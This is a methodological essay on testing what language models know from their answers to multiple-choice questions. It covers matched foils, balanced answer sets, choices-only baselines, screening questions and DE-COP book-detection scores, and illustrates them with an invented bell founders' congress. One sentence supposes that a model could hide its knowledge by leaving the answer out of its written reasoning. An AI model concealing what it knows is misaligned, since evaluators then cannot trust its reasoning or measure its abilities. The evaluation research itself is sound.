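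A writer can remove most differences in wording by rearranging the true option to make the foil. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small models whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. They made some foils, though only 73, by swapping two parts of the true conclusion, leaving almost exactly the same words. A model with 0.6 billion parameters answered "yes" to everything, but a probe on its activations scored the true conclusion above a same-word foil about 90% of the time. Word frequency, length and tokenisation can't explain that result.

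The bell founders' version would pair "the bell founders met in Vienna and the organ builders in Graz" with a copy that swaps the cities. Both sentences use the same words, but a naive model may still assign a higher probability to bell founders meeting in the capital than to organ builders meeting there.

### Foils that match the true option in frequency

To match foils on frequency, the tester counts how often the true option appears in a large body of text and chooses foils of the same type with similar counts. If the true option is Vienna, the foils might be Budapest, Prague and Berlin.

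Counting strings misses synonyms, so Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, measured how common each option is as a concept. They combined all of a question's options into one search query, leaving out the question, and retrieved the five closest passages from Wikipedia. They assigned each passage to the option it most resembled. An option that received three of the five passages had a prevalence of 0.6.

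Right answers tended to be more prevalent than foils. On four sets of exam questions with human-written foils, always picking the most prevalent option scored between 0.9 and 9.0 points above chance. The researchers also had several models write new foils. On one set of four-option questions, where chance is 25%, the same strategy scored 39.0% against foils from the largest Qwen model they used and 19.4% against foils from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The Qwen foils were too obscure, while the GPT-OSS foils were, if anything, too well known. Testers who use model-written foils should therefore measure the foils' prevalence, since it can be off in either direction.

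Asking people which option sounds more familiar can't replace measuring how prevalent the options are. Zotos and colleagues asked 106 people to rate the options, and if anything they tended to rate the less prevalent ones as more widely recognised.

Frequency matching fails when the question changes which answer seems likely. "Paris" is much more common than "Antananarivo", but "Antananarivo" is the more natural answer to a question about African capitals. Zotos and colleagues distinguish between prevalence out of context and in context. A tester can match foils to the answer perfectly on the first and still reveal the answer through the second. For example, Berlin may be as common as Vienna in books but still seem a poor guess for a congress with Austrian hosts.

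Models also don't simply prefer common words. In *The One-Word Census*, the most popular answer in a category received 63% of the answers on average, against the 12% that word frequency would predict. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), which used questions about pairs of scientists, the wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of all the questions, but in only 45% to 57% of those that models got wrong, depending on the model and setting. If fame attracted the models, that share would have been higher among their errors. Abdallah and colleagues did find that famous foils hurt Claude and Gemini, so the effect seems to vary with the model and the task. Matching on frequency is worth doing because it takes little effort, but it can't establish foil equivalence.

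### Balanced sets of answers

The tester can also make each answer the true option equally often. The tester starts with a list of facts of the same kind, such as countries and their capitals, keeps the same number of facts for each answer, and offers the same answers with every question. "Kampala" is then the true option for Uganda and a foil for Bhutan.

Wiland and colleagues designed BEAR this way after finding severe imbalances in the answers to an earlier test, LAMA. Wikidata lists so many small polar islands that Antarctica was the right answer to 72% of LAMA's questions about which continent a place was on. A model could have scored 72% on those questions by always answering "Antarctica".

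BEAR has 7,731 questions about 60 kinds of fact. Most kinds have about 23 possible answers, each true for six or seven questions on average. In another 14 kinds, each subject has its own answer. BEAR inserts every possible answer into a sentence such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" and checks whether the model gives the true sentence the highest probability. The 22 models tested scored between 11.4% and 66.9%, and random guessing would have scored 4.7%.

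A little algebra shows what balancing achieves. Suppose that a test has *k* possible answers, offers all of them with every question and makes each one true for *r* questions, so that there are N = kr questions. Let the model's score for answer *a* after a question about subject *s* be

S(s, a) = b(a) + g(s, a) + m(s, a)

Here b(a) is the model's general preference for the answer, whatever the subject. The term g(s, a) is how plausible the answer seems for this subject to a model that lacks the fact. The term m(s, a) is what memory of the fact adds, which is zero in a naive model. If tₛ is the true option for subject *s*, the average lead of the true options over their foils is

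L = (1/N) Σₛ [ S(s, tₛ) − (1/(k − 1)) Σ S(s, a) ], where the inner sum runs over the foils

Now take the general preference for Vienna. It counts fully in favour of the true option in the *r* questions where Vienna is true. In the other (k − 1)r questions Vienna is a foil, and the preference counts against the true option with a weight of 1/(k − 1). The total is

r·b(Vienna) − (k − 1)r · b(Vienna)/(k − 1) = 0

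The same holds for every other answer, so b disappears. For a naive model this leaves

L = (average of g for the true options) − (average of g for the foils)

Balancing how often each option is correct doesn't remove a plausible link between a subject and its answer. For example, a test might ask where four invented congresses met: watchmakers in Geneva, diamond cutters in Antwerp, gondola builders in Venice and bell founders in Vienna. Each city is the true option once and a foil three times, so the set is balanced, and a model that always answers "Vienna" scores 25%. But a model trained on no text about these congresses can still get the first three right by associating each trade with its city. If it defaults to Vienna for the bell founders, it scores 100%.

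The tester can cancel out a plausible link between a subject and an answer by making it the same for a whole group of subjects. Saynova and colleagues warned that a model may answer "Sweden" just because a name sounds Swedish. If the test includes only people with Swedish-sounding names, with equal numbers born in Sweden, Finland and the United States, the sound of the name favours Sweden in every question and cancels out as a general preference for Sweden would. This works only for links the tester has thought of.

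Holtzman and colleagues roughly remove the general preference, b, from a single question without balancing. They divide an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". Like balancing, this leaves g in place.

Even for b, balancing works only on average. A model that always chooses Vienna gets every Vienna question right and all the others wrong. Its score on the whole set equals the chance rate, but its naive choice rate on the bell founders' question is still 1. A tester can therefore use a balanced set to measure how much a model knows about congresses in general, but not to show that it knows about the bell founders' congress.

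A strong preference for certain answers can also hide knowledge. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) rebalanced LAMA's questions so that every answer was correct equally often. The models' predictions hardly changed, and for each kind of fact the five most frequent predictions still covered more than half of the questions. Favoring these answers no longer raised the models' scores, but it may have overridden some facts they had learned.

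The algebra also assumes that an answer's score doesn't depend on which other options are present. This is true in BEAR, where the model sees one sentence at a time, but not when the model sees a list. Ovcharov replaced the foils in 197 exam questions with the right answers to other questions from the same legal field, matched for type and length. Without seeing the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right option 38.6% of the time with the original foils and 16.8% with the new ones, well below the chance rate of 25%. Ovcharov had chosen the new foils for their similarity to the question, so they also resembled each other, and the right answer stood out. Choosing foils for their similarity to the right answer reversed the bias. None of the selection rules Ovcharov tried brought the model to 25%.

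Villuri and colleagues avoided this problem by showing one option at a time and using answers with almost no content of their own. They described an ant's path on a grid and asked the model whether it ended at a given point, such as (−3, 2). To make the foils, they swapped end points among all the paths with the same number of moves so that no path kept its own. A probe given only the end point scored exactly 0.500, the value for guessing, but few facts about the world can be interchanged this way.

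### Foils from the model's own answers

If a question asks whom someone married and the tester picks foils at random from all the people in the world, any model can rule out most of them. To get harder foils, Gekhman and colleagues used the tested model's own wrong answers. They collected its most probable answer and 1,000 random samples, and had another model compare each one with the answer in the database. If the database answer was not among those collected, which happened in 64% of questions on average, they added it manually.

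They then measured knowledge by comparing pairs:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

Random scores would give a K of about 0.5, however many foils there are. The Volvo question had two right and four wrong answers, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The probe ordered all eight pairs correctly, the probability of "True" ordered five correctly, and the product formula ordered three correctly.

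This method automatically finds foils that a person might not think of, such as "BMW" for a Volvo bus. It also matches many features at once, because the model determines the type, length and style of the foils. But it matches these features to the model's preferences rather than to the true option, which changes what the test measures.

The foils are answers that the model is inclined to give. A copy of the model without the fact would also be inclined to give many of them, and would often prefer them to a true option that it had never produced, so the naive choice rate is below the chance rate. Compared with the same results on ordinary foils, favouring the true option is therefore stronger evidence of knowledge, and failing to favour it is weaker evidence of ignorance.

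The product formula is at the greatest disadvantage, because an answer that never appears in 1,000 samples nearly always has a very low probability. But this disadvantage alone does not explain the 40% gap between the probe and the outputs, since Gekhman and colleagues compared the probe with the best output-based measure, which was always the probability of "True".

The researchers trained their probe on questions that the model answered correctly, with its most probable answer as the right example and a less typical sample as the wrong one. The probe could therefore have learned to recognise the model's most probable answer instead of the true one. But then it would have placed answers that the model never gave near the bottom of its ranking, and in 9% of questions it ranked such an answer first. If the probe had learned to recognise the style of the database, that could still explain those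 cases.

The sample also depends on the model's training data. Suppose a model trained on the proceedings answers "Vienna" 990 times out of 1,000 and "Budapest" ten times, while a model not trained on them answers "Vienna" 600 times, "Berlin" 250 times and "Paris" 150 times. Sampling from each model would produce different foils, and a difference between their scores might come from the foils alone. A tester who uses a naive model as a control should therefore give it the foils sampled from the tested model. The naive model may still choose those foils less often, because it tends to give different wrong answers.

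Where a model knows a fact very well, there may be no wrong answers to sample. Gekhman and colleagues dropped the roughly 8% of questions for which every sample was right, which excluded the facts their models knew best. *LUMOS* (2026) instead trains a probe on one right and one wrong answer per question. It takes the wrong answer from the model's own output if possible, and otherwise picks one of the remaining options at random. The probe therefore trains on tempting foils where the model is unsure and mostly on easy ones where it is sure, so the difficulty of the foils varies with the knowledge the researchers want to measure.

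When answers are longer, wrong samples often look wrong. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe picked a right answer from four samples on 34 of 39 questions, compared with 23 expected from random choice. But a rule that used only surface features, such as length and the presence of a final answer, succeeded on 35. On 26 of the 39 questions, it was enough to avoid a sample that contained no readable answer. The researcher then drew new samples until all four contained a readable answer, and surface features still did about as well as the probe. Villuri and colleagues likewise found that ten features of the visible text matched or beat probes on freely generated answers. Testers who use sampled foils should always compare their results with what surface features alone can achieve.

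### Screening the finished questions

Whatever method the tester uses, some questions will still give the answer away. The tester can try to find these with a naive respondent and remove them, as Ovcharov did with the whole judges' exam. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the options of each question, eight times in varying orders, and Ovcharov rejected questions on which it picked the right option five times or more. This left 8,128 of the 11,990 questions.

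On these, Haiku picked the right option only 20.4% of the time, which is below chance because the filter tends to keep questions on which Haiku prefers a foil. Ten of the twelve other models scored about as well as their habit of favouring certain positions in the list would predict. But GPT-5.6 picked the right option 51.5% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Ovcharov tested later, 49.3%. When Ovcharov hid a foil and asked Gemini to supply it, Gemini reproduced the wording almost exactly in 8.6% of cases, so it may have seen some of the exam in training. But it picked the right option no more often on those questions than on others, which suggests that memory of the exam does not explain its score. Ovcharov did not run this check on GPT-5.6. Both models may know enough law to recognise a correct legal statement.

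Screening with a weaker model removes only the clues that model can use. Ovcharov recommends screening with several models from different companies and accepting that fewer questions will survive. The tester also needs to remeasure the naive choice rate on the surviving questions, using respondents that took no part in the selection and are as capable as the model under test.

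## Prompts that withhold the information needed to answer

The easiest way to find a naive respondent as capable as the tested model is to use the same model with information withheld from the prompt. For example, a tester asks a multiple-choice question about where a congress of bell founders met, then runs the model again without the question, or without the name of the congress. If the model still favours Vienna, the tester treats that preference as the part of the original result that ignorance explains and subtracts it. Both runs share the model's biases, such as a tendency to choose capitals or long options, which a different model might lack. However, withholding information from the prompt doesn't remove the fact from the model, if the model ever had it.

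### Scoring the options without the question

For the answer-only baseline, the tester scores each option as a text on its own. Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, used the average log-probability per token. For an option *a* of L tokens, the two scores are

with the question: s(a | q) = (1/L) Σ log P(aᵢ | q, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

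answer only: s(a) = (1/L) Σ log P(aᵢ | a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

The share of questions on which the true option has the highest s(a) estimates the naive choice rate. In the Vienna question, "Vienna" would almost certainly have the highest s(a), because texts mention it far more often than Melk, Retz or Zwettl.

Hoffmann and colleagues tried this on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. On PIQA, which offers two ways of doing a household task, Gopher chose correctly 80.5% of the time with the question and 73.2% without it. Its score was 30 points above the chance rate but 7 points above the answer-only baseline. On HellaSwag, which offers four endings to a short story, it scored 79.1% with the story and 57.0% without it. On WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, the baseline was 50.8%, so using the chance rate of 50% instead would have given nearly the same result.

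The baseline also depended on the size of the model. On HellaSwag it rose from 25.8% for a model with 44 million parameters to 57.0% for Gopher. A tester who used the smallest model as the control for Gopher would have concluded that the foils contained no clues to the right answer.

The start of a text is an odd place for an answer, and Holtzman and colleagues found that models' probabilities there vary wildly. This is why they compare the question with a neutral phrase instead of with nothing. In logarithms, an option's corrected score is

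C(a) = log P(a | question) − log P(a | neutral phrase)

On OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions, this correction raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 33.2% to 58.0%. Given only the neutral phrase, the model ranked the right answer first just 10.6% of the time. The right answers were less likely strings than the foils, so comparing the uncorrected score with the 25% chance rate would have hidden much of the model's ability to answer the questions. On an easy set of school science questions, the correction lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. The model ranked the right answer first 36.2% of the time on that set when given only the neutral phrase, so the uncorrected score may have been partly due to the right answers being likelier strings.

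An invented example shows what remains after the correction. It compares a model that read the proceedings of the bell founders' congress with a naive model that did not. The example also includes a glove makers' congress, which never took place.

| Text before the answer | Model | P(Vienna) | P(Melk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The place is" | both | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| "The 1911 International Congress of Glove Makers met in" | both | 0.12 | 0.0004 |
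| "The 1911 International Congress of Bell Founders met in" | naive | 0.12 | 0.0004 |
| "The 1911 International Congress of Bell Founders met in" | informed | 0.60 | 0.0004 |

With "The place is" as the neutral phrase and natural logarithms, Vienna's corrected lead over Melk is

informed model: log(0.60/0.01) − log(0.0004/0.0001) = 4.1 − 1.4 = 2.7

naive model: log(0.12/0.01) − log(0.0004/0.0001) = 2.5 − 1.4 = 1.1

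The naive model still favours Vienna. The neutral phrase corrects for how common the word is, but it doesn't mention a congress, so it can't correct for the tendency of congresses to meet in capitals.

### Replacing the subject

The tester can keep that tendency in the control by changing only the subject of the question. With the glove makers' congress in place of the neutral phrase, the leads become

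informed model: log(0.60/0.12) − log(0.0004/0.0004) = 1.6

naive model: log(0.12/0.12) − log(0.0004/0.0004) = 0

Now only the model that read the proceedings favours Vienna.

Researchers first withheld this information by replacing the subject of a sentence with a blank. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* compared a model's predictions for these sentences with its predictions for the complete ones. The correlation exceeded 0.6 for more than half of the kinds of fact, so the rest of the sentence largely determined the answer, whoever the subject was.

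Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, found that BERT gave "Christian" a probability of about 90% when they asked for the religion of a blank. They measured the bias of a sentence frame T as

bias = JS(P(y | T), U)

where U gives every possible answer the same probability and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Always giving the frame's favourite answer scored 5.2% on the unbalanced LAMA test when people had written the frames. It scored 16.5% when the researchers used frames that an algorithm had tuned for accuracy. Those tuned frames had seemed much better at drawing out knowledge, with a total accuracy of 49.4% against 37.1%, but a good part of the improvement came from guessing common answers.

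Xu and colleagues then removed the bias inside the model. They took the activations at the final layer for the complete sentence and subtracted those for the blanked one:

corrected activations = V(T with subject) − V(T with blank)

Accuracy on the unbalanced tests fell, as expected if some correct answers had come from the frame. But some wrong answers became right. When asked about the religion of Albanians, BERT had answered "Christian". After the subtraction it answered "Muslim", a fact it had learned but that the frame's bias had hidden.

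Replacing the subject's name with a blank removes too much when the name itself is a clue to the answer. Saynova and colleagues give the example of Astrid Lindgren, whose name sounds Swedish. A blank would remove that clue along with her identity, so the tester would mistake a guess based on the name for memory. An invented Swedish name would be a better control. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) warns that names can carry demographic, cultural and frequency signals that affect a model's answers whether or not it has learned about the person.

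The length of a name can matter when the tester reads activations, because a longer name moves everything after it to a different position. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) first compared Nikola Tesla with an invented Ludvig von Vogelkirche, whose name is seven tokens longer. It then repeated the comparison using invented names with the same number of tokens as the real ones, such as Halvard Kessler, and the result held. The activations for Tesla pointed to words such as "alternating current", while those for the invented names pointed only to fragments of the names.

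A real subject brings a fact of its own. If the glove makers had really met in Budapest and the model knew it, P(Vienna) would be low in the control and the bell founders' lead would look too large. The tester can reduce this problem by averaging over J different subjects:

C(a) = log P(a | q) − (1/J) Σ log P(a | qⱼ)

Each replacement should suggest Vienna about as strongly as bell founding does. A congress of waltz composers would suggest it more strongly, and a congress of gondola builders less.

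### Showing only the options

Many tests show the model all the options at once, and many commercial models don't reveal their probabilities. In both cases the tester can use a choices-only prompt, which lists the lettered options without the question and asks for a letter. If the model picks Vienna in 12 of 20 shuffled lists, the estimated naive choice rate is

n̂ = 12/20 = 0.60

Unlike the answer-only baseline, a choices-only prompt lets the model compare the options. A model has to see all four towns to notice that Vienna is the only capital among them. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave choices-only prompts to four models on three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models clearly beat the strategy of always picking the most common letter. On two of the benchmarks, they also did better with the whole list than when they judged each option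 separately, so they were relying partly on differences between the options.

The researchers also checked whether the models had memorised the tests. They showed each question with four copies of the right answer, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could beat the baseline, and almost none did.

A model may do badly on a choices-only prompt even when the options contain strong clues. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to find the right answer from the options alone. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option exam, compared with 23% when the same model was prompted without training. The trained model also scored 93% on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up part of HellaSwag, compared with 87% on the original, although choices-only prompts do less well on GoldenSwag. The cleaning had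 made the clues harder to use from a prompt without removing them. A clue that a model finds only after training may not affect its ordinary answers, but a probe trained on the options is likely to find it.

The choices-only prompt also removes clues in the question that make some answers more plausible than others. Suppose the tested model picks Vienna in 95% of trials with the question and 60% without it. Suppose also that naive respondents who see the question pick Vienna 80% of the time, because they know it concerns an international congress. Recognition then adds 15 points, but a tester using the choices-only control would conclude that it adds 35, more than twice the true figure.

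### Discarding questions that give the answer away

A tester with a large set of questions can use choices-only prompts to decide which to keep. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 four-option questions on biology related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest option scored 46%, so the test needed some control.

The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 32B only the answer options, and the models picked the right one 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1% of the time. The researchers discarded the 405 questions that all three models got right and called the other 868 "robust". Their own model, trained on unfiltered text, scored 52.8% on the full set, 73.3% on the discarded questions and 43.2% on the robust ones.

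If the three models had guessed independently among four options, the number of questions on which all were right would have been about

1,273 × (1/4)³ = 20

The models were clearly not guessing blindly, but their individual scores had already shown that. It is more informative to ask how often three independent models with those scores would all be right:

1,273 × 0.547 × 0.514 × 0.501 = 179

The actual number was more than twice as high, so the models tended to succeed on the same questions. Either the wording of those options contained clues that all three could use, or they concerned biology that all three knew.

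The robust questions still contain some clues. Each model was right on every discarded question, so its choices-only score on the rest follows from its score *n* on the full set and the share *d* of questions discarded:

n′ = (n − d) / (1 − d)

With d = 0.318, this gives 34% for Llama 3.3, 29% for Llama 4 Scout and 27% for OLMo, all still above chance.

Stricter screening would have pushed these scores below chance. The formula gives a value below the chance rate *c* as soon as

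d > (n − c) / (1 − c)

For OLMo the threshold is 33.5% of the questions, or 22 more than the researchers discarded. If a tester discards every question that a single model gets right, that model necessarily scores zero on the rest.

Some of this drop is luck, which disappears when the model answers again. The rest remains, and also affects naive respondents who took no part in the screening. Suppose a tester has 100 questions about congresses. In 30 of them the true option is a capital, and naive respondents pick it 80% of the time. In the other 70 the congress met in a small town and a capital is among the foils, so naive respondents pick the true option 10% of the time. Overall, they pick the true option 31% of the time.

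The tester now discards every question that one naive respondent gets right. About 6 of the 30 questions survive, and 63 of the 70. A second naive respondent with the same inclinations can expect to get

(6 × 0.80 + 63 × 0.10) / 69 = 16%

The questions left after screening are mostly ones with a tempting foil. A tester who assumes that an ignorant model would score 25% on them will underestimate a model's knowledge by up to 9 points. Ovcharov's screening of the judges' exam had a milder effect of the same kind.

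### When the model can work out the question

Screening can also discard questions that models answer using the knowledge the tester wants to measure. One example from O'Brien and colleagues is a discarded question about what the polymerase of an influenza virus does. The right option is that it copies the virus's RNA genome, and the foils describe things that this enzyme doesn't do. A model with some knowledge of virology could recognise the true description without the question. But the right option is also the longest, so a model with no such knowledge might pick it too, and the screening cannot distinguish the two cases. The researchers' results suggest that knowledge played a large part, since a model they trained without such biology texts scored 24 points lower than its unfiltered counterpart on the discarded questions but less than 9 points lower on the robust ones.

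Models can reconstruct many questions from their answer options alone. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, showed models only the answer choices of 2,576 medical exam questions and asked them to write the missing questions. Another model judged whether each result matched the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.9% and the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 9.3%. The experiment can't show whether a model remembered a question from its training data or inferred it from distinctive options.

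Either way, a model that has reconstructed the question is no longer a naive respondent. Suppose that it reconstructs a share *r* of the questions and then answers them as accurately as if it had seen them. If A is its accuracy with the question and *u* its accuracy when it sees only the options and fails to reconstruct the question, the choices-only score is

n̂ = rA + (1 − r)u

and the difference that the tester reports is

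A − n̂ = (1 − r)(A − u)

With an *r* of 0.27, the control would remove about a quarter of the effect. This figure is rough because Nananukul and Kejriwal explicitly asked models for the missing question, and a model asked only for a letter may not try to find it. The control also tends to remove more of the effect on questions the model knows better. Models were 7.4 points more accurate on questions they could reconstruct than on the others, and the gap was 14.5 points when they had to answer without any options.

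In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models choices-only prompts, which show the answer options without the question, from three exams. All the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of four-option school science questions. Writing out their reasoning before answering raised the models' choices-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and exam.

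The researchers then read 180 of the written answers. In some, the models relied on crude cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number on the list. More often they recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements or guessed the missing question. The guessed question matched the original 83% of the time on ARC when the model then picked the right option, but only 9% of the time when it picked a wrong one. A model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer, but GPT-5 could predict the chosen option from the reasoning more than 90% of the time.

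Changing the options is a more direct test. One question asked which object best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat, and offered a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine as the only object not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model picked the glass bottle, so it had used a shortcut the first time. In the Vienna question, the tester could swap the small towns for other capitals and see whether the model still prefers Vienna when shown only the options.

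To separate shortcuts from reconstruction, *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) counts a question as having a shortcut only if models can answer it from the options alone and the question they infer does not match the original. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, models could answer 83% of the questions from the options alone, but only 6% counted as having shortcuts.

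The rule makes sense for an exam, where a model that has worked out the question still has to answer it, but it is too lenient for a recognition test. From a list of Vienna, Melk, Retz and Zwettl, a model might infer that the question asks which Austrian town hosted an international congress. That is close to the original question, so under the rule it would not count as a shortcut. But the model may then pick Vienna because congresses usually meet in capitals, without knowing anything about the bell founders. Even when a model has reconstructed the question, the tester still has to find out how an ignorant respondent would answer it.

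The tester can also hold back the options at first. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared several ways of presenting questions, using 27 models and 15 benchmarks. It found that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to how models performed elsewhere only when the models finished reasoning before they saw the options. A tester could ask the model to think about where the bell founders met before showing it the four towns. This stops the model from working backwards from the list, but the model can still guess that a congress met in the capital. A model that hides what it knows can also leave Vienna out of its written reasoning.

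## Questions whose answers the model cannot have learned

Even when a prompt withholds the question, the model may know the answer. To ensure that the model can only guess, a tester can ask a complete question about something the model cannot have learned, such as an event that never happened or a book published after its training data ends.

The tester hopes that these guesses show the naive choice rate of the real question. Let A be how often the model picks the true option of the real question, and *n* the naive choice rate of that question. Let *u* be how often the model picks the option that counts as true in the unlearnable questions. The tester reports

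A − u = (A − n) + (n − u)

The first bracket is the effect of recognition. The second is an error, which is zero only if ignorant respondents pick the true option equally often in both sets. Suppose the tester compares the bell founders' congress with congresses held after the training data ends, many of which met in resorts and conference centres far from any capital. If the model picks the true option for 40% of these, and *A* and *n* are 95% and 80% as before, the tester reports an effect of 55 points when recognition adds 15.

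### Invented questions with predictable answers

Inventing a question seems to be the safest way to ensure that a model cannot have learned the answer. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama families write four-option questions about concepts that don't exist, then answer each other's. In each of 17 subjects, every model wrote 20 questions directly, marking one option as correct, and another 20 after composing a textbook paragraph about an invented concept. One of the 8,840 questions asks which celestial event heralds the return of the Enlightened Sage in the Zorban faith.

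The answering models saw the question and the shuffled options but not the paragraph. When they did not refuse to answer, they picked the marked option 54% of the time on the direct questions and 86% on the questions written from a paragraph. Some pairs of models reached 96%. A tester who compared these figures with the 25% expected by chance would wrongly conclude that the models knew a great deal about the Zorban faith.

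Memory can explain very little of this, because Google searches for over 90% of the concepts found nothing relevant. (A few questions were less fictional than intended. One asks about quantum tunnelling, which is real.)

The foils partly explain this. In the questions written from a paragraph, the marked option was the longest of the four more than half the time for most of the writing models, while length was barely a clue in the direct questions. The researchers also had four open models score each option as a continuation of the question, without showing them the list, and took the option with the lowest perplexity, meaning the one whose tokens were most predictable to the model on average. This rule picked the marked option about 33% of the time in the direct questions and 49% to 56% of the time in those written from a paragraph, depending on the model.

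Three of the researchers then guessed the answers to 340 questions themselves and got 35% and 55% right. They used clues such as repeated words. For example, one question concerned a company with a high rate of "Flibulation", and only the option marked as correct mentioned Flibulation.

These clues overlap, so their effects cannot simply be added up. The best human or perplexity score still falls about 19 points short of the models on the direct questions and 30 points short on the others. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the models use more complex features, perhaps relations between the options. The list of options is not the full explanation, though, because four GPT models still sometimes produced answers close to the options when the researchers hid them.

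The most likely explanation is that models trained on similar text also make things up in similar ways. GPT-2 and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, which are older and learned from much less text, scored at or barely above chance on the same questions. Mistral 7B did about as well before it was trained as a chat assistant as it did afterward. A tester who tried the invented questions on GPT-NeoX would have wrongly concluded that the foils were equivalent, much as a tester using the smallest model in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment would have.

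The agreement also depends on what the models invent. When they made up stories instead of textbook concepts and asked, for example, what message an antique locket contained, the two figures were 54% and 58%. The name of an invented concept often hints at its definition, but a locket could contain almost any message. A question about where a congress met is probably more like the locket question, but even on the stories the models did twice as well as chance.

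All 13 models date from 2023 or 2024, and the 2025 version of the paper by Zhou and colleagues leaves Gemini, Qwen and reasoning models to future work. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined nonexistent software modules that models refer to in code. More than one model had invented the same module in 55% of cases, compared with 25% for other kinds of invented code. *The One-Word Census* also found strong shared preferences. Neither of these later studies repeats the experiment with invented questions, but they give a tester no reason to expect newer models to guess independently.

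The tester can remove the agreement between the model's preferences and the true answers by drawing the "true" option at random from the list of k options. An ignorant model is then right 1/k of the time on average, however strong its preferences. Random canaries, texts with randomly drawn content that a developer plants in the training data, rely on this. But the organisers of the bell founders' congress chose Vienna for the same reasons that make it a good guess, and a control with random answers leaves out those reasons, which would help an ignorant model answer the real question.

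### A book among its paraphrases

Real facts from after the end of the training data do not have this problem, because actual events determine which option is true. DE-COP, in which a model has to tell a book's own passage from three paraphrases of it, uses such facts as its control. Duarte and colleagues took about 34 passages from each book suspected of being in the training data and had Claude 2 write the paraphrases. In most of their experiments, the passages were around 128 tokens long.

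The model answered each question with the four options in all 4! = 24 orders, so a preference for "A" or "D" could not favour the original. A book with 34 passages produces 34 × 24 = 816 answers, and its score is the share that are correct. The researchers scored new books the same way. They used 165 books altogether, counted those from 2023 onwards as unseen, and left out books from 2022 because some models might have read them.

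To summarise how well the scores separate suspect from new books, they used the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen suspect book scores higher than a randomly chosen new one, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(suspect > new) + ½ P(suspect = new)

An AUC of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means every suspect book outscores every new one. DE-COP averaged 0.921 over five models, ranging from 0.863 for GPT-3, which was tested on only 70 books, to 0.972 for Llama 2 70B. A much cruder method, which compares a text's probability with that of the same text in lower case, averaged 0.900. On scientific papers, which developers are known to train on, DE-COP scored 0.908 with Claude 2.1 but only 0.726 with Llama 2 70B.

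High separation is evidence of reading only if an ignorant model would find the old and new books equally hard. Duarte and colleagues checked this with ten people, who picked the original 34% of the time and did slightly better on the new books than on the old ones. They took this as a sign that paraphrases were no easier to spot for the old books than for the new ones. However, some of the ten were not native English speakers, and the older books often used more formal language. The trivia quiz described earlier also showed that one kind of naive response can predict another poorly.

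The results also depended on which model wrote the foils. Claude 2.1 reached an AUC of 0.948 when its predecessor Claude 2.0 had written the paraphrases and 0.884 when ChatGPT had. The researchers suggest that a model may be slightly better at recognising text it has generated itself, which would help it to rule out the foils. But if this helped equally with old and new books, it would not necessarily have improved the separation between them. The result therefore probably depends on how a particular paraphraser handles old and new books.

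Two other differences could produce a high AUC even if the model had read none of the suspect books. The first is publication date. A passage in the formal English of an old novel stands out among three paraphrases in modern prose much more than a passage from 2023 does, so an ignorant model could score higher on the old books.

The second is fame. Most of the suspect books were bestsellers, and readers have quoted and discussed them all over the internet, where a model could learn the wording of many passages. Such a model resembles an informed innocent, because it recognises the text without having been trained on the book itself.

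### Books behind a paywall

Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, applied DE-COP to 34 technical books that O'Reilly Media published between 2020 and 2024. The narrow range of dates and subjects makes the comparison fairer than one between classic novels and new releases. The researchers have an interest in the outcome because one of them runs the publisher.

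On text behind the publisher's paywall, GPT-4o had an AUC of 0.82, GPT-4o Mini 0.56, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.54. For GPT-4o, only five of the 24 books were published after the training data ended. Pairing each of the 19 older books with each of the five newer ones gives 95 pairs, and an AUC of 0.82 means that the older book scored higher in about 78 of them. When the researchers shuffled the labels "old" and "new" among the books, 5% of the shuffles gave an AUC of 0.75 or more. The result is suggestive but rests on very few books.

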